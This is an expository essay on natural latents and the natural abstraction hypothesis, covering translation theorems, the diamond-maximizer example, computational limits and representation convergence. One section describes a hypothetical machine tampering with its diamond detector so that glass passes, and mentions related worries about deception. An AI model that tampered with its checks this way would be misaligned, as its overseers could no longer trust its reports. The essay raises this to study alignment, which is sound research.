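Wentworth replied that physics strongly restricts the choice of variables. Things interact directly with what is near them, so we should divide the world into local patches. He thought it made no sense to use variables that blend the states of five widely separated patches, and an evolving creature's senses wouldn't normally deliver such blends. The only choice left is how to describe each patch, which is harmless.

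One reviewer was tentatively sceptical. Physicists often describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance and direction from it, which is reasonable even though the centre of mass depends on all the particles at once. The reviewer also pointed out that many small local changes can add up to a large one. For example, we could go along a row of a thousand bits from left to right, replacing each bit with the exclusive-or of itself and its updated left neighbour. Each step involves only two adjacent bits, but the last bit ends up recording whether the row originally had an odd number of ones.

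Wentworth's reply works best for raw sensory data. Each light-sensitive cell in an eye receives light from a small part of the scene, and a physicist usually calculates a centre of mass from positions that someone measured separately. But from far enough away, two stars that orbit each other look like a single point of light, and their gravitational pull depends almost entirely on their total mass and centre of mass. A distant observer therefore learns roughly where the midpoint is without learning the two positions. So locality rules out bizarre lists of variables, but it doesn't determine one list for observers at every distance.

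Wentworth and Lorell usually picture their two observables as separated in space or time, but their theorem holds for any division the agents share.

### Who needs the concept of pressure?

In 2024 another critic raised a different objection with Wentworth, arguing that pressure is useful to us because we are large creatures who care about large-scale patterns. Pressure would not help someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule, because the molecule could be anywhere in the box whatever the pressure was.

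Wentworth answered that pressure, volume and temperature may tell this person very little about the molecule's later position, but nothing else the person could measure would add to that, because chaos soon makes any measurement of the molecule useless. Observers can ignore some of what they detect, but their instruments limit which details they can track.

By the end, the two agreed that a natural abstraction summarises what a particular observer can detect, so observers with different senses may have different abstractions. If we define an abstraction as a summary for predicting one chosen quantity, it also depends on the observer's goals.

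Wentworth expects such differences to matter less as observers become more capable. Human eyes can't see infrared light, but people have built thermal cameras. General knowledge is also useful for many goals. If players find out how to win a game only near the end, a sensible player spends the early turns collecting resources and information that would be useful under many possible rules. Such a player will learn many concepts and be able to pick up others when they become relevant.

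This is plausible but hasn't been proved, and the critic wanted a more quantitative argument. A commenter objected that understanding a new concept may first require learning many simpler ones that build on each other, which a limited mind might not manage. If so, two capable agents with different goals could learn different concepts even though both were able to learn the same ones.

### A game with 36 pixels

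In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Alfred Harwood, who later helped find the flaw in the resampling proof, argues more broadly that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", even if it explores the same world as a system with a colour camera. A tarantula couldn't form our concept of Bulgaria, whatever role it had in the country.

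His clearest example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the pixel under it. One player gets a point for each black pixel in the top half at the end and for each white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory could list what to do at each of the 36 positions, but if training penalises long programs, the player will probably learn to sort positions into "top half" and "bottom half". A second player has the same senses and limits but gets points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. It doesn't need the two halves and will sort positions into "rim" and "centre".

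So different goals are enough to produce different abstractions. Harwood considers restricting the hypothesis to systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, but this would bring it close to the trivial claim that identical systems use identical concepts.

In the most detailed reply in the comments, the commenter accepts only that the systems need mostly the same environment. The commenter argues that different senses make convergence harder, so it requires more capable systems, just as people eventually learned to use radio and microwaves without being able to see them. The hypothesis is supposed to hold despite different goals and constraints, provided that these reward general-purpose ability and the systems achieve it. If such systems failed to converge, the hypothesis would be false.

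According to this reply, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or narrow agents use some of them, and a fully general agent must be able to use nearly all. An agent could avoid them by simulating every particle, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by using a poor abstraction, which would make its predictions worse. Reasoning correctly with little computation requires the natural abstractions.

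Harwood's game doesn't test this claim, because the two halves of the grid aren't natural latents. Each round starts from a random grid, so the pixels are independent and the only natural latent over them is a constant. The halves come from the scoring rule. As another commenter pointed out, they would become part of the environment if the players had to predict each other. Suppose both players play perfectly and we look at finished grids, an equal number from each. The two players' grids differ in 18 of the 36 pixels. We can then tell who played from either the left or the right side alone, and the player's identity determines everything else, so that identity is an exact natural latent over the two sides.

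The game does show that agents may rely on concepts that come from their goals rather than from patterns in their data. The theory of natural latents doesn't cover those concepts.

The claim that natural abstractions form a discrete set is also hard to apply to continuous quantities. Alice can divide a coin's bias into ten ranges or eleven, and start the ranges at slightly different points, with nearly the same errors. We could treat all these divisions as versions of one concept, "the bias", but we would then need a looser standard for when two concepts match.

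### Testing the gas example

In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls his account of the gas "territory-first" because it depends mostly on the physics of the gas and hardly at all on any particular mind. In February 2026, a critic with a background in theoretical physics argued that the account involves observers' choices even in this favourable case.

The critic's main objection concerns entropy, which Boltzmann defined using the number of microscopic states that look the same on a large scale. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so to count states we must first divide the possibilities into small cells. Classical physics doesn't determine the cells, and the critic concludes that different observers could end up with different large-scale variables.

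The size of the cells doesn't matter. Each particle has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so halving the cells' width in every direction adds six bits per particle to the entropy of every large-scale state. For a fixed number of particles, the differences in entropy between states stay the same, and temperature and pressure depend only on those differences. The mediation condition doesn't depend on the cells either, because mutual information approaches a fixed value as the cells shrink.

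The choice of which large-scale quantities to observe matters more, and the critic is partly right about it. In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2003), Shalizi and Moore had already worked out how much depends on this choice. Their observer chooses some quantities to measure repeatedly and predict. Two histories of measurements belong to the same state if they give the same probabilities for all future measurements. This is the coarsest grouping that loses no predictive information, and it is essentially unique, so once the observer has chosen the quantities, the dynamics of the system determine the states.

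These states may include something the observer left out. For example, a magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it has been exposed to before. Someone who measures only the applied field would have to either keep track of that history or measure the magnetisation, which summarises it.

Shalizi and Moore consider a cubic centimetre of argon with a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. Its internal energy still fluctuates slightly, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. If we measure it every millisecond, the current value gives 28.9 bits of information about later ones. Specifying the exact microscopic state takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only about half of those give information about the states from one nanosecond later onwards.

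In terms of natural latents, the current energy mediates exactly between the measurements up to now and the later ones. The measurements up to now determine the energy, while the later ones leave 4.4 bits of uncertainty about it. So any other observer's latent that mediates exactly between the same two sets of measurements leaves at most 4.4 of the energy's 33.3 bits uncertain, whatever that observer's goals are.

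Observers with different questions may still need different states. Someone who wants to predict the flow of a gas needs its density at each point, while someone who wants to predict only the total needs much less information. Shalizi and Moore conclude that both levels of description are correct. They also note that if we measure the pressure and energy of a litre of gas only once a year, one measurement may not help us predict the next.

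The critic also objects that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but light has a temperature too, and it contains no molecules. This seems to support Wentworth. The air and the radiation in a hot oven consist of different things, but the same temperature can be measured from either, as redundancy requires.

The critic also points out that the laws of motion work equally well in reverse. To explain why entropy rises towards the future and not the past, physicists also assume that the universe began with very low entropy. This assumption has little effect on which quantities summarise a gas that is already in equilibrium.

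The argument from chaos depends on what the observer knows, though. Wentworth assumes some uncertainty about the initial state, which is reasonable for a gas, but knowing how a system was prepared can sometimes reveal much more than its large-scale properties do. In spin-echo experiments, atomic nuclei gradually seem to lose their magnetic alignment until a radio pulse brings it back. Someone who knew only the sample's current magnetisation couldn't predict the recovery.

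The critic has a stronger case for doubting how far the example generalises. The usual derivation of a gas's equilibrium behaviour assumes that its particles barely interact, and physicists use different theories at different scales, which don't always merge smoothly. A gas in equilibrium is unusually simple, so even if its energy is an objective summary, we can't conclude that everyday concepts such as "tree" are too.

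### Natural kinds

Philosophers have a similar debate about natural kinds, groupings that reflect the structure of the world and not just human interests. Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date, and blue otherwise. We define "grue" using green, blue and the date, but people who had grown up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define "green" using those words and the date. As with the two particles, we can define either description in terms of the other, so logic alone doesn't favour one. Wentworth tries to use locality to choose between such descriptions.

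Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. This is close to the idea of a natural latent. One commenter, discussing observer-dependence, gave the example of a tree species' typical genome, which we can estimate from any moderately large sample of the trees and which explains much of what they have in common. John Dupré argued that we can classify the same things in many ways that each reflect real structure, and that our purposes determine which one we use. Shalizi and Moore's different levels of description fit his view well.

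### Which differences does the translation theorem tolerate?

Differences in the sharpness of the observers' senses affect translation in only one direction. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a photograph of a bike, where any small patch of the bike shows its colour. In a black-and-white copy, a red bike and a green one might be the same shade of grey, so the patches would no longer show which it was. Duller senses can therefore break redundancy, but they can't break mediation, because if two patches are independent given some latent, their black-and-white copies are too.

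Suppose Alice sees only the black-and-white copy, Bob sees the colour original, and they make the same predictions about the black-and-white patches. Bob's latent mediates between the colour patches, so it also mediates between the black-and-white ones. It therefore determines every concept that Alice can recover from each of her patches. But Alice may be unable to express some of Bob's concepts, such as "red".

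The theorem applies to the other differences as follows, assuming that Alice has a natural latent over her two observables.

| How Bob differs from Alice | Must his latent determine hers? |
|---|---|
| He uses other units or labels for each observable | Yes |
| He has different goals | Yes, if his latent still mediates between her observables; if he has no reason to model them, it may not |
| He has sharper senses | Yes, if his latent mediates between his sharper versions of her observables |
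| He has duller senses | Only if each of his blurred observables still reveals her latent |
| He makes predictions over other distances or timescales | No, unless his latent also mediates between her observables |
| His variables mix hers, as the midpoint and separation do | No, and his latent may give no information about hers |

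## Do these definitions let us find our concepts in another agent's model?

In Arbital's diamond maximizer example, the programmers wrote the goal in terms of atoms, and it no longer referred to anything once the machine's model switched to protons, neutrons and electrons. The translation theorem guarantees that some concepts carry over between two such models. To find out whether diamond is one of them, we need two observables that both models predict. Instrument readings might work, but lists of atoms won't, because the new model contains no type-6 (carbon) objects.

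### Two halves of one crystal

Suppose someone X-rays the left half of a lump of carbon and then the right half, producing two scattering patterns, X1 and X2. Diamond and graphite give different patterns, so either pattern shows which material the lump is. If half of all lumps are diamond and each pattern indicates the wrong material one time in a thousand, each redundancy error is about 0.011 bits. Any latent that mediates perfectly between the patterns then leaves at most 0.023 bits of uncertainty about whether the lump is diamond. Someone guessing the material from that latent would be wrong at most about once in 88 tries.

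The label "diamond" isn't a natural latent here. The rows of atoms in a single crystal run in the same directions throughout, so the left pattern helps to predict the right one even if we know the material. Specifying those directions to within about a degree takes roughly 19 bits, none of which the label provides. But if the machine's latents mediate, the programmers' concept only has to be redundant.

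The machine must also assign the same joint probabilities to the two patterns as the programmers do. This agreement is plausible because X-rays scatter off electrons, and learning about neutrons hardly changes the predicted patterns. Agreement would be less plausible for measurements of how well the lump conducts heat, which depends on the mix of carbon isotopes. People usually adopt a new theory because it predicts something better, so the programmers should choose observables that the old theory already predicted well.

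A full description of every particle in the lump mediates between the patterns. If that description is the machine's latent, the theorem implies only that the arrangement of the particles determines whether the lump is diamond, which physicists already accept. The result is more useful if someone finds a small mediator. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a hypothetical case in which a researcher finds a few directions in a neural network's activity that make two observables independent. Those directions must encode any concept that people can recover from either observable alone, though they may encode other things too.

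Even then the programmers wouldn't have recovered their goal, which was to have as much diamond as possible. The material is redundant over patches of a crystal but the amount isn't, because a patch from the middle gives no information about how far the crystal extends. To measure the amount, the programmers would have to apply the translated label to every small region of the world and add up the results.

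### Rare lumps and fake ones

The guarantee holds on average over the lumps that both models expect. In lonsdaleite, a rare form of carbon, each atom bonds to four others, as in diamond, but the layers stack differently. If one lump in a million is lonsdaleite, a label that counts it as diamond and a label that doesn't differ by only 0.00002 bits. Both easily satisfy the redundancy condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out either one. A machine that found lonsdaleite easier to make than diamond could fill the universe with it, and the average over past lumps would not have revealed the risk. If an arrangement has probability zero in the shared predictions, the theorem doesn't constrain its label.

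The choice of observables determines whether a label can distinguish carbon-14 from ordinary carbon. A diamond made of carbon-14 scatters X-rays almost exactly like an ordinary one, so a label computed from the scattering patterns counts it as diamond. If the observables included radiation counts, either half would also reveal the isotope. The programmers would then have to decide whether their concept depends on the isotope, as Arbital said they would.

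Fakes are a more serious problem. The theorem's translation recipe applies the programmers' test to a pattern the machine's model generates from its latent. If the machine has tampered with the detector so that glass gives the diamond pattern, the recipe returns "diamond". ARC's human simulator fails in the same way. Tampering may be too rare to affect the average, but a machine searching for high-scoring plans will look for such cases. One commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* worried that relying on the latents that make two observables independent could run into the usual problems of deception.

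### A translation that takes too long

The theorem shows that a function from the machine's latent to ours exists, but computing it may take longer than anyone has. Cryptography provides the clearest example, a one-way permutation. This is a function f that pairs each string of n bits with exactly one other string of n bits. Computing f(s) from s is quick, but no feasible method recovers s from f(s) more than a negligible fraction of the time. (Cryptographers assume that such functions exist.)

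Suppose both observables contain the same random 256-bit string s, along with some private noise. Alice's latent is s and Bob's is f(s), where f is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but can be inverted only by trying inputs. Each is an exact natural latent, and each determines the other, so both conditional entropies are zero. Alice can compute Bob's latent immediately, but Bob would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible strings to find hers.

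The recipe fails here because Bob can't generate an observable from f(s) without first finding s. It would also fail if Alice couldn't recognise her own concept in an observable. But if Bob can quickly generate observables from his latent, and Alice can quickly apply her test, the translation is quick too. A machine that plans by predicting its future sensor readings has to do roughly what Bob does here, which is to generate observables quickly from its latents. So for the diamond maximizer, codes are probably a smaller obstacle than fakes, or than finding which of its internal variables mediate.

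### Information for observers with limited time

Ordinary information theory ignores this difficulty. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can read them. The paper therefore measures information relative to V, the set of prediction methods an observer can use:

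I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average surprisal, in bits, that any method in V can achieve when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function. With a smaller V, decrypting a message can increase this difference, which the data processing inequality rules out for mutual information.

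Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from which. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation can contain a lot of information about a variable even when a given method can extract little of it. We could let V be a set of simple readouts and measure how well the best one recovers "diamond" from the machine's internal state. But finding that readout would require labelled examples, and ARC showed that labels from easy cases also fit a reporter that imitates humans.

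In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) limit the observer's computing time instead. They look for the program that gives the shortest total description of the data while running within the time limit. They call the program's length epiplexity, and it measures how much structure the observer can find. The time-bounded entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program.

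They prove that this measure differs between the two directions of a one-way permutation f. If X is a uniformly random string of length n and Y = f(X), the time-bounded entropy of X given Y exceeds that of Y given X by more than any fixed multiple of log n, once n is large enough. This guaranteed gap is modest, since log n is only about 20 when n is a million. They also trained a neural network on a simple rule for updating a row of black and white cells. Researchers believe this rule is hard to reverse. The network predicted the later row from the earlier one as well as possible, but fell short of the best possible prediction in the other direction.

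In a related experiment, some of the starting cells were hidden. The network eventually learned to make the best possible predictions, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This is consistent with the network trying every combination of values for the hidden cells.

None of this yet gives a theorem about feasible translation. The proof that a mediator determines every redundant variable relies on splitting information into parts and regrouping them. This works for ordinary information because it doesn't depend on the order in which we learn things, but time-bounded entropy does, so the proof doesn't carry over.

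### Finding the latent in the first place

So far the programmers have known which concept to look for. If they don't, a machine would have to find natural latents from the distribution alone. Exact latents are easy to find this way when the table of joint probabilities is small, because we can read off its separate blocks. But a ten-by-ten patch of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, too many to list in a table. Finding approximate latents by brute force is even harder, because an observable with only 20 values can be sorted into groups in more than 50 trillion ways.

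*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* avoids the search. It redraws each variable once from its distribution given the original values of all the others, and takes the full set of redrawn values as the latent. With three batches of 500 rolls of a die, we would replace each batch with new rolls, generated using the bias estimated from the other two original batches. The new batches approximately preserve the bias, but not the chance details of the original rolls.

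The post proves that if any good natural latent exists, the redrawn values are also a fairly good one, with errors up to about nine times as large. The proof requires at least three variables. It uses the stochastic definition, so redundancy errors measure only what the other variables would add. The post tests this on 24 measurements of one quantity, each with a typical error half as large as the quantity's spread.

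| Error, in bits | The quantity itself | The redrawn measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, from one measurement alone | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, with one measurement left out | 0.030 | 0.030 |

The method did as well as the true quantity without using it. By the theorem, the method's error on the second row also implies that no latent over these measurements can have both its mediation error and its single-measurement redundancy error below about 0.13 bits.

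However, the result isn't a usable concept. For a crystal, it would be a set of imaginary patches with the right material and orientation, and we would still have to work out what they had in common. Redrawing each variable also means sampling from its distribution given all the others, which can be hard in a large model. When asked how to apply the method to a language model, one of the post's writers replied that people would normally find an internal signal some other way and then check whether it satisfies the conditions. Whether to check by sampling data or by analysing the model's mechanism was still an open question.

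No feasible method can find every natural latent if secure codes exist. Finzi and colleagues describe a widely used random number generator that encrypts 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key. If X1 is the first thousand outputs and X2 is the next thousand, the key fixes both batches, so it mediates between them. Either batch also almost certainly determines the key in principle, so the key is a natural latent. But if the code is secure, no feasible test can tell the two batches from unrelated random numbers, so a method that found the latent would break the code.

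Missing this latent does little harm, since no feasible mind would form the concept from the outputs. The example matters more for checking a proposed latent, because our tests may find no remaining dependence between the observables even when some exists.

### What does "one of those" refer to?

Wentworth and Lorell describe the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. If we treat diamond as a kind, its general properties could likewise be a natural latent between individual diamonds. But if an agent already knows diamonds' general properties for certain, they have zero entropy for that agent. Every latent then trivially determines them, so the guarantee is empty.

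*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, from July 2024, avoids this by measuring description length instead of uncertainty. Its characters are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners with unlimited computing power who look for the shortest programs that reproduce their data. A customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a drawing of it on the menu to check, then brings what the customer expected. The puzzle is how they agreed on the category after so little pointing.

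Let x₁ to xₙ be detailed descriptions of individual drinks, written as strings of bits. A summary Λ and a separate string of details for each drink together reproduce all the descriptions. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: the summary and all the details together are about as short as any description of the whole collection can be.
- Redundancy: for each drink, the summary and some string of details are about as short as any description of that drink alone can be.

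Mediation requires the summary to include anything that several drinks share, since repeating it would waste space, and redundancy requires it to exclude anything that some drink lacks. If the customer and the bartender each find a summary that meets both conditions, a short program converts either summary into the other. The program's length is at most proportional to the sum of the errors in the conditions and the logarithm of the length of the shortest description of the data.

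This works for a bar that serves only vodka. For a bar that serves several kinds of drink, the post adds the condition that drinks in different groups share no information. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 have one summary, drinks 3 and 4 another, and drinks 6 and 8 a third. Two drinks must be in the same group exactly when they share information, so there is only one way to divide them. Pointing at drink 7 then picks out the group of drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7.

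If this worked in general, it would supply the short list of candidate meanings that de Blanc's search and ARC's reporter lacked. But it assumes that both inductors have seen the same drinks and that both already divide the scene into drinks. The post calls this second assumption its "most egregious simplification". The inductors also use the same programming language and background knowledge. The post notes that they could use different languages if we add a term for translating between them to the error, but this term might be large for very different minds.

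Real categories usually have something in common. Lagers and stouts are both beers, so the rule puts them in one group. But two lagers have more in common than a lager and a stout, so no single summary meets both conditions for the whole group. According to the post, the inductors already know about beer in general, so only the remaining information has to separate into distinct groups. One commenter asked for more justification of this step and noted that the post gives no rigorous examples of such summaries. The commenter suggested constructing one by feeding random strings into a fixed, complicated program and using the outputs as the data.

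The short program that converts one summary into the other may also be extremely slow. If Alice's summary is a string s and Bob's is f(s) for a one-way permutation f, a program that recovers s from f(s) by trying every string is only a few lines long, but it takes impractically long to run when s is long. Solomonoff inductors could still use it because they have unlimited computing time.

### Love and humour

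Wentworth's plan is to find a suitable target among a machine's concepts and aim the machine's planning at it, which depends on finding human concepts in the machine's model. He argued in 2020 that people's values concern latents in their own models. He expects that everyday concepts can generally be built from natural latents, though many will need several latents with different conditions.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objects that some concepts depend on having a particular kind of mind. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural concepts for humans but much less so for AI systems.

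The theory has a partial answer, because human minds are part of the world that the machine has to predict. If two large audiences hear the same joke, we can estimate how funny people find it from either audience's laughter. Once we know how funny people find it, we learn little more about one audience's laughter from the other's. So "how funny people find this joke" is close to a natural latent over audiences, and a machine could have this concept without finding jokes funny itself. This answer holds only if the machine predicts audiences about as well as we do, and only for the kinds of joke and audience that both we and the machine predict.

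The commenter's other argument is harder to answer. What people will come to value as they learn more and reflect also seems to depend on how their minds work, so an AI system would need to aim at something like what we would want after such reflection. We can't infer that from any two present observations. It therefore fails the redundancy condition, and the commenter doubts that a machine would learn the concept without being taught it.

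A reviewer who had independently hoped for a theory like Wentworth's was also doubtful. The reviewer accepted the gas example but asked whether the idea could extend to windows. Defining "window" by what we can infer about one window from all the others seemed circular, since we must already know which objects are windows. The drinks in the bar raise the same problem. The reviewer also guessed that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit vastly many abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would determine which ones it used. The reviewer was therefore much less optimistic than Wentworth about describing human values this way.

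Even if we found the right concept in a machine, the machine might use it only to predict what people mean by "love", so we would still have to connect its goals to the concept. In the discussion of Wentworth's plan, a commenter doubts that any simple change could do this reliably. They imagine editing the mind of someone who will spend 50 years alone on an island, so that the person keeps working on a chosen mathematical problem. To solve it, the person must be free to ask which questions are worth pursuing, and that freedom would also lead them to ask why they are working on this problem. Another commenter replies that people can easily work out what they would do if they had different goals, so their ability to plan must be fairly independent of their actual goals. The first commenter accepts this for ten minutes of work, but not for 50 years.

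## Do different minds converge on the same concepts?

We can find one of our concepts in a machine's model only if the machine has formed something close to it. Universality, the part of the natural abstraction hypothesis that concerns minds, implies that capable machines usually do. The 2023 review of Wentworth's work divides universality into four claims. The theorems on natural latents help support some of them, but most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

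### Four claims about minds

The most basic claim is that most minds draw their abstractions from the same small pool. One mind may track how fast a gear turns and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom in it. The theorems partly support this. Any latent that mediates between two observables determines their natural latent, so a mind whose latents explain everything the observables have in common must contain the natural latent. Every redundant variable is a function of the natural latent, so a mind that kept only redundant variables would keep nothing outside the pool. But no theorem rules out a mind that also keeps a complete record of one observable.

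A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objects that different languages, cultures and academic fields produce different abstractions, even though people have nearly identical brains. A defender of the hypothesis can answer that each group uses a different part of a shared pool of natural abstractions. That answer makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless someone specifies the pool in advance.

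The review next claims that the pool is roughly discrete. For a gear, this would mean that minds track speed and temperature themselves, with little ambiguity, rather than one of the endless combinations of the two, such as speed multiplied by temperature or by temperature squared. No theorem shows this. Natural latents are unique only up to relabelling, and speed and temperature together contain the same information as speed and the product of the two. Condensation separates latents by the observables they concern, but speed and temperature both concern every patch of the gear. A second gear that meshes with the first would help separate them, because the speed of one gear determines the speed of the other, while their temperatures can differ. So how discrete the pool is may depend on how many different things a concept has to help predict.

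Another claim is that general-purpose minds can learn the whole pool. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one soon after a first snowfall. If people and AI systems can learn each other's concepts in the same way, people could eventually understand all of a machine's concepts except any that are too large for a human brain. The translation theorem shows that one agent's latent determines another's, but the one-way permutation example shows that computing the second from the first can be infeasible. One reader of the review therefore asked for more learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning requires.

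The last claim is that humans and neural networks both use the pool. It is about existing minds, so we have to test it by experiment.

### What a proof would need

In Wentworth's terminology, a selection theorem is a result of the form "a system under this selection pressure will develop this property". Here the pressure would be training or evolution, and the property would be the use of natural latents. At the time of the review, he guessed that universality applies to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", but a theorem would need a more exact description of those systems. It would also have to prove that the resulting minds have latents that mediate, which the translation theorem assumes.

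One of Wentworth and Lorell's two informal arguments starts from limited bandwidth. A system that predicts one observable from another often has to pass the information through a narrow channel, such as a small layer of a network. The natural latent is the smallest mediator, so the channel should carry it.

We can make this precise when an exact natural latent Λ exists. Suppose the system computes a message M from X1 and uses only M to predict X2. Let δ be the information about X2 that the message loses, I(X1;X2) − I(M;X2). This loss equals I(X1;X2|M), which is the mediation error of M. Because a mediator determines every redundant variable,

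H(Λ|M) ≤ δ and H(M|Λ) ≤ H(M) − H(Λ) + δ

If the message loses nothing and has no more entropy than Λ, both quantities are zero, so M is Λ with different labels. This is a small selection theorem, but it applies only to ideal predictors with a channel of the right width. If the channel is wider, the message can include irrelevant details of X1. If it is narrower, the system has to leave out part of Λ, and its goals may determine which part.

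The other argument starts from robustness, since a system may have to work when some of its inputs are missing or faulty. For example, an animal may need to recognise a predator from either its shape or its sound. A variable that gives the same answer from either input is redundant, and the natural latent is the largest redundant variable. But a constant also gives the same answer from every input, so robustness only limits what a system keeps, and the reason to learn anything has to come from the need to predict.

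### Learning in small steps

Neither argument explains how a mind would find the natural latent. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth suggests that an explanation will probably need singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the geometry of its possible solutions. A commenter replies that the standard version of the theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which considers every setting of the network's weights. Evolution and the usual training methods search only near the current setting, so the result depends on the path they take.

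The commenter imagines a solution with 1,000 parts that is useless until it is complete. A local method can find it only by luck, which takes on the order of e¹⁰⁰⁰ᶜ steps, where c is a constant that depends on the method. If the network can build the solution from useful chunks of at most 50 parts, it needs only on the order of e⁵⁰ᶜ steps. The commenter hadn't worked this out rigorously, but points to a known example in which a network has to learn whether a hidden subset of its input bits contains an odd number of ones. Knowing only part of the subset doesn't improve the network's predictions.

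We can adapt this to natural latents. Let X1 and X2 each be 1,000 random bits, and choose 50 secret positions, the same in both strings. Suppose the number of ones in those positions is either odd in both strings or even in both, and the strings are otherwise independent. Whether the number is odd is then an exact natural latent. An ideal Bayesian learner could identify the positions from roughly 300 pairs of strings, and a program that solves systems of equations could do it with about 1,000 pairs. A network that learns in small steps would probably never find them, although it could use the concept if it had it.

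Most everyday concepts are probably not like this. You can still infer something about one half of a dog from the other, so a network can improve gradually. But a selection theorem would have to exclude cases like the hidden positions, and that requires assumptions about how minds learn as well as about the world.

### The same task, learned differently

Researchers can test for convergence in small networks, where they can work out exactly what each network has learned. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements, the network has to predict the result of doing one after the other.

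The networks Chughtai and colleagues examined all used the same general method. They converted each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplied the matrices and read off the answer. But several families of matrices, called irreducible representations, can do this, and different networks used different ones. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random seed, most networks used two families and some used more. A one-dimensional family and a four-dimensional family were the most common, and one six-dimensional family never appeared. The networks didn't always use the most efficient families, and transformers used fewer families than simpler networks. The researchers concluded that their results support weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and count against strong universality, in which networks share specific features and circuits.

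The training data were the same, so shared data alone doesn't guarantee shared internals. But the experiment isn't a fair test of natural latents. If the two inputs are random, any two of the three values (the inputs and the answer) are independent of each other but together determine the third. This is the exclusive-or example with 120 values in place of two. Only a constant can be worked out from each of the three alone, so the theory gives no reason to expect a shared concept in this experiment.

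The 2023 review also lists mixed results from more ordinary networks. Different image networks often develop similar features and circuits, but an early comparison found some features in only one network. Repeated training runs of the language model BERT produced models that generalised differently to new tasks.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

Most research on larger networks compares how they arrange their inputs. A network turns each image or sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measured agreement between two networks by finding each item's nearest neighbours in both spaces and calculating the share that matched.

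Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. Better language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models, but the similarity score reached only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours were shared. The researchers left open whether this was strong similarity with some noise or weak similarity.

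"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks favour simple solutions. The argument about size partly conflicts with the bandwidth argument, because a larger network can also store more irrelevant details, and the preference for simplicity would have to keep those out.

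Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealised world of discrete events, where no sensor loses any information. They consider networks that learn to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. For an ideal network of this kind, the similarity between observations a and b equals their pointwise mutual information, plus a constant:

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. It is the same for images, sounds and words, because each kind of observation contains the same information about the events. So all the networks end up with the same similarities.

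This result is closer to a premise of the translation theorem than to its conclusion. In the bag of coins, the pointwise mutual information is 0.71 bits for two heads and −1.47 bits for one head and one tail. Alice and Bob agree on these values because they make the same predictions, but Alice's coin doesn't correspond to Bob's switch. Two networks could therefore have identical similarities but different latents.

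Geometry can still provide indirect evidence. In the table with two separate blocks, the pointwise mutual information is 1 bit for any two values in the same block and minus infinity for values in different blocks. The values closest to each other are exactly those that share a natural latent. If networks had a natural latent in common, we would expect them to share neighbourhoods, but shared neighbourhoods don't prove that the networks have a latent in common.

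Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues as evidence that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations. They consider convergence the default outcome in practice but acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed. Studies from 2026 make the evidence look weaker.

### What survives better controls?

Larger networks can score higher on similarity measures by chance, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Measures that compare the overall geometry give a positive score even to unrelated networks, and this score grows with the number of dimensions in the embeddings. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score.

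To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what shuffled data could easily produce. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the similarity score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall geometry, but stayed at about 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

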